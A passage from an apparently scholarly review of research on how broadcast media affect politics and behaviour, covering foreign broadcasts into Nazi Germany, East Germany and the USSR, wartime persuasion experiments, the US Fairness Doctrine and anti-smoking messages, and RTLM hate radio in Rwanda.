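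Penalties for listening probably made the BBC's audience more hostile to the regime as well as smaller, because people who already distrusted the regime had more reason to risk prison for a news bulletin than its supporters did. Foreign stations may therefore have had the same problem as American party newspapers, whose readers mostly agreed with them already. That would help explain why the BBC had so little effect in Germany until bombing gave other people a reason to doubt their government.

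### West German television in East Germany

The communists who governed East Germany after the war controlled its media, but most East Germans could watch West German television, which was in their own language and covered East German politics. The authorities never made watching it a crime, except for soldiers and the police. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west, but this was so unpopular that the party soon gave up. By the 1980s, between 85% and 90% of East Germans regularly watched Western channels.

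Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in *Opium for the Masses* that West German television had helped stabilise the East German regime, although many scholars had assumed the broadcasts weakened it. They used a survey from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Wall fell. A state institute had given anonymous questionnaires to 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight of the country's fifteen districts. It collected the answers in a sealed urn to reassure respondents.

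One of the eight was Dresden, in the south-east, where distance and hills kept out the Western signal. East Germans called the area the "valley of the clueless". In the survey, 64% of Dresden respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere. Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime about equally, but this comparison is misleading if dissatisfied people were more likely to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used a person's district to predict whether they watched, an instrumental-variable design like Rubin's.

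With this correction, watching Western television raised support for the regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller put at 11–15%. The result held for three questions, which asked whether respondents believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and agreed with how the state used its power.

The likely reason is that people watched for entertainment. Viewers' satisfaction with their leisure was 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller also considered whether reports of crime and unemployment had made East Germans like the West less. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference was not statistically significant.

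The weakness of this design is that it compares one district with seven others. Although the sample has thousands of people, the result depends on Dresden being like the others in everything but television. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts on 24 social and economic measures, and on votes in 1946, and found nothing unusual about Dresden. They also found a similar effect when they replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 people from Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception, in an earlier survey.

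Applications to leave East Germany are further evidence, because people could lose their jobs for applying. In 1988 Dresden had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties that could receive Western television had about half as many applications as counties that could not, so differences between Dresden and the rest of the country cannot fully explain the gap.

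When the authorities ordered the East German town of Weissenberg to take down an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and party officials replied that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate. But in August 1988, after receiving such reports, the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

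### The protests of 1953 and 1989

Western broadcasts could have helped protesters coordinate without making people less content. In the autumn of 1989, East German media first ignored the growing demonstrations and then blamed them on a few thugs. West German television showed the crowds, so viewers could see how many others were protesting and that some protests succeeded.

Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared parts of East Germany with and without a West German television signal and found no evidence that television had spread protests there. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the test with better data, as they describe in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015). They collected 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, mainly from police and secret police records,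 and calculated the Western signal in each county. After adjusting for more than twenty differences between counties, they found that access to West German television did not affect the likelihood of protest.

In June 1953 a strike by East Berlin building workers grew into a national uprising, which Soviet tanks put down. Observers on both sides credited RIAS, an American-run station in West Berlin, with spreading it. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared municipalities with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no sign that the broadcasts had spread the protests. They think people more likely heard about the protests from friends, relatives and colleagues.

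Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, compared different times instead of places and reached a different conclusion. In the first phase of the revolution, protests increased when West German news gave them more coverage. The coverage may have encouraged protest, but journalists also pay more attention to a movement that is already growing.

The two methods could both be right. If people in Dresden heard the news from viewers elsewhere or on Western radio, television could have spread the protests everywhere without creating a difference between counties. Kern and Hainmueller's own result suggests another possibility, that television made people more content but also told them when others were marching, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Dresden also had a particular reason for unrest in October 1989, when trains carrying East German refugees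 to the West passed through the city and crowds fought the police around the station.

### Radio Liberty and the Russian election of 1991

Radio Liberty was an American station that broadcast to the Soviet Union in Russian and other local languages. The CIA secretly funded it until the early 1970s. The Soviet authorities jammed it from its first broadcasts in 1953 until late 1988. Jammers worked best at close range and were mostly in cities, so reception was often better in the countryside.

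Nobody could poll Soviet listeners openly, so the station's researchers interviewed Soviet citizens visiting the West. They used simulation software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the audience at home, as the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* describes. But the size of the audience does not measure the broadcasts' influence, because the listeners had chosen the station themselves.

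Garcia-Arenas, in his 2016 doctoral thesis *Essays on political economy*, got around this problem by using the ionosphere, as Gagliarducci and colleagues did for Italy. He used NASA measurements of it to estimate how well each Russian electoral district could receive Radio Liberty, and compared this with the vote in June 1991, when Russians elected a president for the first time. Boris Yeltsin, who had left the Communist Party a year earlier, won with 57%. Garcia-Arenas found that better reception significantly raised Yeltsin's vote and reduced support for the communists.

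Because the ballot was secret, voters did not need to know what their neighbours would do, so this looks more like persuasion than coordination. The jamming had stopped two and a half years earlier, which gave the station time to reach ordinary listeners as well as determined ones. However, Garcia-Arenas compared average conditions in different districts, while the Italian study followed the same towns from month to month. Districts far apart may differ in politics as well as reception, but his placebo tests and survey evidence both supported his result.

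Two months after the election, hardline communists tried to depose the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the Hoover Institution, surveys by local institutes found that 24% of people in Kiev, 30% in Yerevan and 38% in Riga listened to Radio Liberty's Russian service during the coup. Gorbachev, who was held prisoner in his Crimean holiday home, said he had followed events on Western stations. Yeltsin then let Radio Liberty open a permanent office in Moscow.

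### News people could use

Foreign broadcasts had the clearest effects where listeners could act on the information. Italian partisans could collect the weapons that Radio Londra had announced, and Russians in 1991 could vote for another candidate. An East German in 1988 could enjoy West German films but had no real choice at elections and no organised movement to join.

The studies disagree about whether such broadcasts changed minds. Gagliarducci and colleagues found little sign of it in Italy, while Adena and colleagues found some in Germany and Garcia-Arenas found more in Russia. Adena and colleagues suggest that Italians had too few radios, with about a million sets in 1944 compared with 16 million in Germany in 1943. But many Italians listened in groups, and the Sicilian survey implies a large audience. The studies' different methods may matter more. Tracking a town month by month can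 detect a quick response to instructions, while comparing places with good and bad reception can also detect opinions that formed over years.

West German television had the opposite effect, probably because of what it broadcast. Differences in research method cannot explain this, because Kern and Hainmueller also compared places. The BBC's Italian and German services and Radio Liberty made programmes for people living under the regime and answered its propaganda. West German television made a few programmes about East Germany, but most of its output was entertainment for West Germans that did not answer East German propaganda.

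## Experiments on two-sided messages and the Fairness Doctrine, 1943–1987

Unlike East Germans, who could choose between their government's programmes and West German ones, American soldiers in the Second World War had to sit through whatever the Army scheduled. Psychologists could therefore play different versions of a message to similar groups of men and compare the results. Their experiments, and later ones with students, show how audiences respond to hearing both sides. From 1949, US regulators tried to ensure that the public heard both sides by requiring radio and television stations to air opposing views on controversial issues.

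### The Army's experiments

During the war the Army showed its men *Why We Fight*, a series of films by the Hollywood director Frank Capra. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured the films' effects by comparing men who had seen them with men who had not. According to a summary of their work that the Social Science Research Council published in 1949, the films taught the men many facts, changed their opinions less, and had little or no effect on their motivation.

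When the team questioned the men again much later, some opinions had shifted further, which Hovland and his colleagues called the sleeper effect. They suggested that men who distrusted the source had discounted the message at first, then forgotten the source and remembered the message. Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the idea on Yale students, who read articles credited to a trusted or a distrusted source. One article, on nuclear submarines, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed students' opinions more at first, but four weeks later the difference had gone. A reply that only discredits the speaker may therefore lose its effect before the speaker's claims do.

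The Army team also wanted to know whether a persuader should mention the other side's arguments. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints an account of the experiment, which took place in April 1945. Eight platoons heard a fifteen-minute recording in which a commentator argued that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. Another eight heard a nineteen-minute version that reached the same conclusion but also mentioned American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. Eight more heard neither. The men had answered a general opinion survey the week before, and the team disguised the second questionnaire as a request for comments on the programmes.

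The two versions had almost the same effect overall, but they persuaded different men. The table gives the percentage of men who moved to a longer estimate minus the percentage who moved to a shorter one, after subtracting the net change among men who heard neither recording.

| Soldiers | One-sided version | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates who had expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
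| High-school graduates who had expected a long war | 39% | 54% |
| Non-graduates who had expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Non-graduates who had expected a long war | 64% | −3% |

The two-sided version did better with everyone except non-graduates who already agreed with the commentator. It may have introduced these men to objections they had never considered. The group was small, since only about a quarter of the men had expected a long war, but the 67-point gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

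Leaving out an important argument hurt the two-sided version more. Many soldiers hoped the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan, but the Army could take no position on that, and neither recording mentioned it. Among men who heard the two-sided version, 23% pointed out the omission, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version. Among men who expected a short war and a great deal of Soviet help, 37% said the two-sided version had done a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided version.

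A single commentator chose which opposing points to mention and how to answer them, so neither recording was a debate. The extra four minutes gave the audience some of the other side's case without weakening the message overall. Both versions moved men towards an answer that turned out to be wrong, since Japan surrendered about three months after Germany.

### Preparing people for the other side

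Lumsdaine and Irving Janis (1953) tested whether one-sided and two-sided messages kept their effect after listeners heard the opposing case. High-school students heard a recorded programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version gave only the arguments for this claim, and the other also mentioned opposing arguments. At first, both were about equally persuasive. A week later, some of the students heard an opposing programme, which removed almost all the effect of the one-sided version but hardly any of the effect of the two-sided one.

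The psychologist William McGuire compared this protection to a vaccine, which prepares the body for a disease by exposing it to a weakened form. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), 168 students at the University of Illinois read short essays about health beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some essays attacked a belief, some gave reasons for it, and some described arguments against it and refuted them. On a scale from 1 to 15, students rated a belief 12.44 on average when they had read nothing about it and 9.94 when they had read only an attack on it.

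| What students read as well as the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments: defence came first | Attack used the refuted arguments: attack came first | Attack used other arguments: defence came first | Attack used other arguments: attack came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons only | – | – | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Refutation and supporting reasons | 11.51 | 12.19 | 11.25 | 11.66 |

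Refuting the attacker's own arguments prevented nearly all the damage and worked about as well after the attack as before it. But refutation alone gave no protection against arguments it had not covered, although earlier experiments had found some protection. Students who read both refutations and supporting reasons resisted the unfamiliar arguments better.

Supporting reasons did the most to strengthen a belief that nobody attacked, raising the average belief score to 13.48, but they gave little protection against an attack. A propagandist with a monopoly may therefore win followers who are confident but easily shaken. Mill had similarly worried that people forget the grounds for opinions nobody is allowed to dispute. However, McGuire's students read everything in a single two-hour session, presented to them as a test of analytic ability, so there was no time for the attack to spread or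 for either message to fade.

### Competing arguments of unequal strength

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, later studied audiences who heard competing arguments. Their experiments used frames, messages that make one consideration seem the most important. A proposal to limit urban growth, for example, can be presented as protecting open countryside or as making houses more expensive. They first asked other people which arguments were persuasive, so they could test strong frames against weak ones.

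In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that two equally strong opposing frames roughly cancelled out. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people read the weak one more often, and sometimes a weak frame backfired and pushed people towards the stronger side. They stressed that a strong frame is only one that people find persuasive, which may appeal to party loyalty or a popular symbol and need not be accurate.

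Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) spread the competing messages over days or weeks. The first message had usually faded by the time the second arrived, and people gave more weight to whichever they had seen last. People who formed firm opinions as they read tended instead to stick with the first message. Equal airtime may therefore not balance the two sides when they speak at different times. In an election campaign, the side that can afford to advertise in the final week has an advantage even if its opponent spent just as much a month earlier.

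### The Fairness Doctrine and cigarettes

The Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, was binding, unlike the voluntary code of 1939 that American broadcasters had written for themselves. Stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. They did not have to give each side equal time, and they could choose the speakers and the format. But if nobody would pay for the other side's reply, the station had to carry it free. The FCC could take a station's record into account when its licence came up for renewal.

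In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a lawyer, asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He argued that advertisements showing youthful, sophisticated smokers presented smoking as desirable and so took one side of a controversy. The station replied that it had covered the health question in its news programmes and had broadcast five free announcements by the American Cancer Society. Banzhaf estimated that it showed five to ten minutes of cigarette commercials every broadcast day.

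The FCC upheld his complaint in June 1967 but refused his request for roughly equal time. Instead, it told stations that carried cigarette commercials to give the other side "a significant amount of time" each week. Broadcasters and tobacco companies objected that an advertisement for a lawful product expressed no view on health that anyone could oppose, and that the FCC's reasoning would logically apply to other products too. The FCC's *In the Matter of Television Station WCBS-TV, New York, N.Y* (1967) rejected these objections that September, citing government reports that normal use of cigarettes could be dangerous, and limited the ruling to cigarettes.

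Banzhaf went to court to demand equal time, and the industry sued to overturn the ruling. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling unchanged in *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). The judges relied more on the stations' general duty to serve the public interest than on the Fairness Doctrine, whose constitutionality other litigants were disputing. They also noted that stations need not give the tobacco companies free time to answer the replies.

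The FCC did not yet treat the dangers of smoking as settled. In November 1967 it told a radio station that if it refused cigarette commercials but broadcast anti-smoking messages, it would have to carry the case for smoking too.

### What the replies did to smoking

*The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) reports that the three big television networks broadcast about 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The 1970 messages would have cost $75 million at market rates, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* also gives a ratio of about one anti-smoking message to three cigarette advertisements. Before 1967, free health announcements were rare and seldom appeared in prime time.

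Lewit and colleagues used a national health survey that questioned 12- to 17-year-olds, without their parents present, between March 1966 and March 1970. A third of the interviews took place before the ruling. In the sample they analysed, 14.6% of those interviewed before the ruling smoked, and 12.4% of those interviewed afterwards. After adjusting for cigarette prices, family background, region and other differences, they estimated that the smoking rate was 3.0 percentage points lower while the replies were on the air. Young people who smoked cut down little or not at all.

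The effect was largest in the first year, when teenage smoking was 5.2 points lower than before. It was 2.1 points lower in the second year and 2.6 points lower in the third, but neither of these figures was statistically significant. Lewit and colleagues think the first burst of messages was a shock, after which smoking resumed an upward trend.

Opponents of the policy cited government surveys in which smoking among 12- to 18-year-olds rose from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970, apparently showing that the anti-smoking replies had failed. But the 1968 survey was taken after the replies had begun, when teenage smoking was at its lowest, so it could not show how far smoking had already fallen.

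The estimate's main weakness is that it compares periods instead of places. The replies aired across the country at once, so the method would attribute to them any fall in teenage smoking after June 1967 that had another cause. The economists partly addressed this by comparing young people who watched different amounts of television. Before the ruling, each extra hour of viewing was associated with a smoking rate 1.1 points higher. Afterwards the difference was only 0.3 points, as one would expect if television had begun to carry replies. Young people who watched more television may have differed from the rest in other ways, but those differences could explain the change only if they shrank at the same time.

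Researchers disagreed about the replies' effect on adults. James Hamilton (1972) and two later studies concluded that the replies significantly reduced the number of cigarettes smoked per person. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, thought instead that smokers were still reacting slowly to the Surgeon General's report of 1964, in which the government's chief medical adviser linked smoking to lung cancer. All four studies only distinguished years with replies from years without, and did not count the messages broadcast each year.

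The National Cancer Institute cites an estimate that the replies lowered consumption by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while advertising raised it by only 95. The estimate for the replies is probably too high. Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, calculates that consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while the replies were on the air. Adults smoked around 4,000 cigarettes a year each, so three years of that decline would lower annual consumption by about 300 per person. A reduction of 531 is possible only if smoking would otherwise have risen considerably.

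### The ban on cigarette commercials

Congress banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971. Doron, a political scientist writing in 1979, argued that the tobacco companies had gained from the ban and had expected to. He reasoned that advertising mostly moved smokers between brands while the anti-smoking replies persuaded people to quit, so the industry as a whole would do better without either. In 1968 the brokers Smith, Barney had estimated that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by 25% to 60%, depending on the company. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris, speaking for the industry, told the Senate that the companies were willing to withdraw their commercials.

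Doron found that cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. He compared this with a fall of 2.6% a year before the ban, but the rise is in total sales and the fall is in consumption per person. The adult population was growing quickly as the baby-boom generation came of age, which accounts for part of the rise. The companies also spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, even though they bought more space in print.

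Once cigarette commercials disappeared, stations no longer had to balance them with anti-smoking messages, and the FCC refused to make a rule requiring such messages. Lewit and colleagues report that the number of anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level, and that stations broadcast many of the rest when few young people were watching.

The FCC did free stations to broadcast anti-smoking messages without giving the industry time to respond, reasoning that stations could now reasonably treat the harm from smoking as beyond controversy. Tobacco companies challenged this and lost in the Fourth Circuit's *Larus & Brother Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). Opponents of smoking had nonetheless lost most of their airtime. According to the National Cancer Institute, the United States had no systematic national anti-smoking advertising again until 2000.

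The ban's effect on teenagers is less clear than Doron suggests. Lewit and colleagues used the 1960s survey to predict teenage smoking without either kind of message, and most of their calculations pointed to a small further fall. Instead, the rate rose slightly, from 15.2% in 1970 to 15.6% in 1974. They attribute the difference to inflation, which had made cigarettes about 6% cheaper in real terms. They judged the ban no better or worse than the Fairness Doctrine.

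### How far the cigarette case supports counter-speech

The anti-smoking side had about a third of the advertisers' airtime but seems to have changed behaviour more than they did. This is a better result than the equal-access argument would lead us to expect, and the most obvious reason is that the replies were right. They came from bodies such as the American Cancer Society, repeated the conclusions of government scientists and gave viewers a personal reason to act. The case shows that a well-supported reply can succeed with much less airtime, but not that an accurate reply will beat a false claim when the public has no trusted authority to settle the question.

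The two sides also had different aims. If the advertisers mainly wanted smokers to switch brands, their small effect on total smoking does not mean their messages were weak. An industry executive had an interest in saying that advertising never created new smokers, and Lewit and colleagues suspected that advertising made smoking look attractively adult to teenagers. But after years of commercials, a few more probably made little difference, whereas the replies were new to most viewers. The replies' effect declined rapidly, which suggests that they too would have become routine.

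Other policies were also discouraging smoking at the time. Doron credits the controversy over the 1964 report with a fall of about 4% in total consumption, three years before the replies began. States and cities raised cigarette taxes 23 times in 1965, and no more than a dozen times in any of the previous fourteen years. Lewit and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in price cuts the number of teenagers who smoke by about 12%. The replies' 3.0-point effect was therefore about the same as adding six cents to the price of a pack, which then cost around 31 cents. Lewit and colleagues adjusted for price, so taxes do not explain the fall they attribute to the replies, but a tax would have kept working after viewers got used to the messages.

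### Did the doctrine discourage controversy?

The Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969. The case began when a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook demanded free time to reply. The Court said that the First Amendment was meant to preserve "an uninhibited marketplace of ideas in which truth will ultimately prevail", and that neither the government nor a private station owner should monopolise it.

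Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that Democrats had encouraged demands like Cook's in order to make conservative programmes expensive for stations. The doctrine's critics objected mainly to this expense. A station that broadcast a controversial programme might have to give away time for replies, pay lawyers and defend its record at licence renewal. The cheapest way to comply was to avoid controversy, so that neither side would be heard. Broadcasters had used a similar argument against the cigarette ruling, saying that stations would not dare to disobey it while they waited for the FCC to reconsider. The FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine discouraged the speech it was meant to promote, and stopped enforcing it in 1987.

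Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997) tested this by tracking radio formats before and after 1987. They found that the share of stations offering news, talk and public affairs rose markedly after the doctrine ended, especially on AM, and concluded that the doctrine had suppressed such programmes. The timing is consistent with their conclusion, but AM stations had other reasons to change. Music listeners were moving to FM, which sounded better, and satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988 and showed how profitable the format could be. A count of formats also does not measure whether a station's listeners heard more than one side.

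### Partisan radio after 1987

*From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025) examines Salem Communications, which combined evangelical preaching with conservative political talk and expanded after the repeal, growing from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 by 2005. Much of its income came from religious broadcasters who paid for airtime, as Coughlin had done in the 1930s, so it depended less on advertisers who might avoid controversy.

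McRae measured Salem's effect the way Wang had measured Coughlin's. Between the 1992 and 1996 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 0.8 percentage points more where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. In the quarter of counties with the most evangelical Protestants, the figure was about 1.25 points. Turnout did not change, which suggests that some voters switched sides. McRae found no such effect for two other evangelical networks that concentrated on religious teaching or moral causes, which points to Salem's political talk as the cause.

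The persuasion rate was about 3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, far below the 28% that Wang estimated for Coughlin using a doubtful measure of listening. One of McRae's own checks weakens the result. For 1980–1984, before the company expanded, the estimate was already 0.65 points, nearly as large as the main result and significant at the 10% level. The estimates for the other two earlier periods were not significant.

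The study measures how one partisan network affected its listeners. The repeal's effect on the country is harder to isolate, because the doctrine ended everywhere at once and because in 1996 Congress also removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, which allowed Salem to grow much faster. But the repeal did end the requirement that a station broadcasting one side also present the other to at least some of the same listeners. After 1987 a liberal could still answer Salem's hosts on a different station, but only those of Salem's listeners who changed stations would hear the reply.

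## Hate radio and peace radio, 1991–2015

An American who disliked Salem's hosts could find another station or read a newspaper. In Rwanda in 1994, few people read newspapers or had a television, so most relied on radio for news, and the country had two main stations, the government's Radio Rwanda and Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). Extremists from the Hutu majority had launched RTLM in July 1993 because they wanted a station of their own after moderate opposition parties gained influence in the ministry that ran Radio Rwanda. Other groups applied to start private stations at about the same time, but only RTLM got on the air.

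RTLM attracted listeners with popular music, phone-in shows and gossip. It also denounced the Tutsi, about a tenth of the population, and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army that had invaded from Uganda in 1990. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu. Extremists seized the government, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and announced where particular people could be found.

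Some killers clearly acted on what they heard. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997) describes a car mechanic whose captors let him go after RTLM called for his release. Such cases don't show how much of the killing would have happened without the station.

### Prosecutions and radio reception

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to answer this in *Propaganda and Conflict* by studying radio signal strength in Rwanda's hilly countryside. He used the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters to predict what share of each village's land had reception. He then compared villages in the same commune, the next administrative level up, adjusting for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter.

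He measured violence using data from the *gacaca* courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, most of it by militias, and about 433,000 for attacks as individuals. The data he could match covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

He estimates that the courts prosecuted 62–69% more people in a village with full reception than in one with none. But hardly any village had full reception, and in the median village the signal covered only a tenth of the land. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12–13% more prosecutions. The effect was similar for both kinds of violence, although for individual violence it was significant only at the 10% level.

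Militia violence also depended on reception in the surrounding villages. Where the share of people within 10 kilometres who could receive RTLM was one standard deviation higher, about 48% more people took part in militia violence. Reception further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spread in this way. One killer's account, which Yanagizawa-Drott quotes from a book of interviews, suggests that militia violence spread when reinforcements arrived from neighbouring hills and their enthusiasm put pressure on the local men to join in.

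Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if RTLM had never broadcast. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of the total, to the station. About 22,000 of them were prosecuted for militia violence. He attributes some 6,000 of these to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception nearby.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure. If killers left fewer witnesses alive where RTLM reception was best, the courts would have prosecuted too few people there, and the estimate would be too low. Radio Rwanda could have caused the opposite error by encouraging witnesses to come forward after the genocide, but places with better Radio Rwanda reception had no more prosecutions. A household survey from 1999–2000, which does not depend on the courts, recorded more deaths among the sons of surveyed mothers in villages that RTLM reached.

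The station's effect was weaker where more Hutu had been to primary school, perhaps because they could read newspapers that took a different view. Where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, only its effect on individual violence was weaker. Ordinary people may have thought it riskier to attack a larger group.

### Reception and listening

No data exist on who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott had to rely on who could have received its signal. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that potential reception is a poor substitute for listening data. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organisation. He points out that other signal-strength studies checked their maps against surveys or subscription records, as Adena and colleagues did for Germany.

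Danning's main evidence is that Zambians and Kenyans carried portable radios to the fields, to work and to market. Rwandans also listened in bars, in taxis and at neighbours' houses, and much of their farmland was on slopes, where reception is better. A village with little reception on the map might therefore have had many listeners. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. Danning adds that 34% of households owned a radio, while RTLM's signal reached only about 20% of the population.

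This last comparison proves little, because people also bought radios to hear Radio Rwanda, which had eight transmitters. The broader argument weakens the estimate but does not explain why prosecutions rose with reception. If people outside the signal area heard RTLM, the villages were more alike than they appear on the map, which would normally make the station's effect look smaller than it was. The result would be false only if reception coincided with something else that caused violence. Danning suggests one possibility, a government programme that had resettled many families on hillsides or in valley bottoms. If the terrain influenced where these families settled, the signal map may be systematically wrong.

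He also tested how well reception predicts violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this with different random divisions. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it. Results for each kind of violence were also nearly the same either way.

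So reception helps very little in predicting which villages were the most violent. The effect could still be real but modest, because a factor that caused a tenth of the violence may hardly change the ranking of villages if the model already accounts for their commune and population.

Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. This comparison could miss a real effect of the broadcasts, because coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the RPF's advance ended the killing sooner. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm had found that killing began sooner in communes with more coverage.

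### The timing of the broadcasts and the killers' own accounts

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular idea that RTLM drove the genocide in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). A shorter version of his argument appears in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He first points out that the killing took place nationwide, while the station reached only part of the country. A radio technician testified at the trial of RTLM's founders that the station had a 100-watt transmitter for the capital, Kigali, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. Yanagizawa-Drott's records from the government broadcasting agency list the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. With either figure, much of the country was out of range.

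The timing of the killing also fits badly with RTLM's broadcasts. Killing started immediately in some areas and two weeks or more later in others, and none of the four versions of RTLM's range that Straus tried matched this pattern. Most victims had died by early May, but most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the tribunal quoted came from mid-May onwards. The evidence on broadcasts is thin, though, because the tribunal produced transcripts of only 34, and only four are known to come from the worst month.

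In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random from 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. The prisoners may not have told the truth, but few blamed the radio even though they had a motive to do so.

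These answers conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than they seem to. The 15% who said that radio had led them to take part exceed the 10% he attributes to RTLM, although the question covered every station. A man recruited at his door by militiamen would also have named the militiamen, even if he had been listening to RTLM that morning. The perpetrators who said that radio had incited them also tended to commit more violence and to lead others. Straus thinks that radio had a marginal but real effect, and *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), his later version of the article, reaches the same conclusion.

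The evidence therefore supports the claim that RTLM increased participation, probably most of all by encouraging armed men who then recruited others, but not the claim that radio caused the genocide. Even Yanagizawa-Drott attributes nine tenths of the participation to other causes. His figure of 51,000 is also uncertain, because most of the militia share comes from the effect of nearby reception, and the 95% confidence interval for that effect starts at a quarter of the central estimate. The calculation also ignores what the organisers would have done without the station.

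RTLM may have worked more by coordinating listeners than by persuading them. It told them that the authorities wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish the killers, and it treated Hutu who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutu. Some listeners could therefore have joined the attacks out of greed or fear without believing any of the station's claims about Tutsi. A broadcast that only refuted RTLM's claims would not have made refusing any safer.

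### Why nobody jammed RTLM

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, urged other countries to jam RTLM. On 3 May 1994 the US Committee for Refugees, an advocacy group, publicly asked the American government to do so. Two days later Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, replied to the White House that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive" and that it would be wiser to help with relief (Ferroggiaro 2001, *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*).

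A Pentagon memo of 9 June, included in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), gives more detailed reasons against jamming RTLM. No ground station outside Rwanda could jam it effectively. The only suitable aircraft, Commando Solo, cost about $8,500 an hour to fly, had little protection against attack and would have had to jam around the clock. Government lawyers believed that jamming without UN approval would break international agreements on radio transmission. Officials feared that, even with approval, whoever did the jamming would no longer seem neutral.

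At $8,500 an hour, jamming would have cost about $204,000 a day. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a Pentagon estimate of $4 million for the whole operation, enough for less than three weeks of flying. American officials also knew little about what RTLM was broadcasting. *Rwandan Radios* (Mann, 1994), a State Department memo, explains that US monitors in Nairobi could pick up only shortwave, which RTLM apparently did not use, so they relied on second-hand reports. The memo also included a report that RPF shelling had silenced the station on 17 April, but the tribunal later quoted its broadcasts from May and June.

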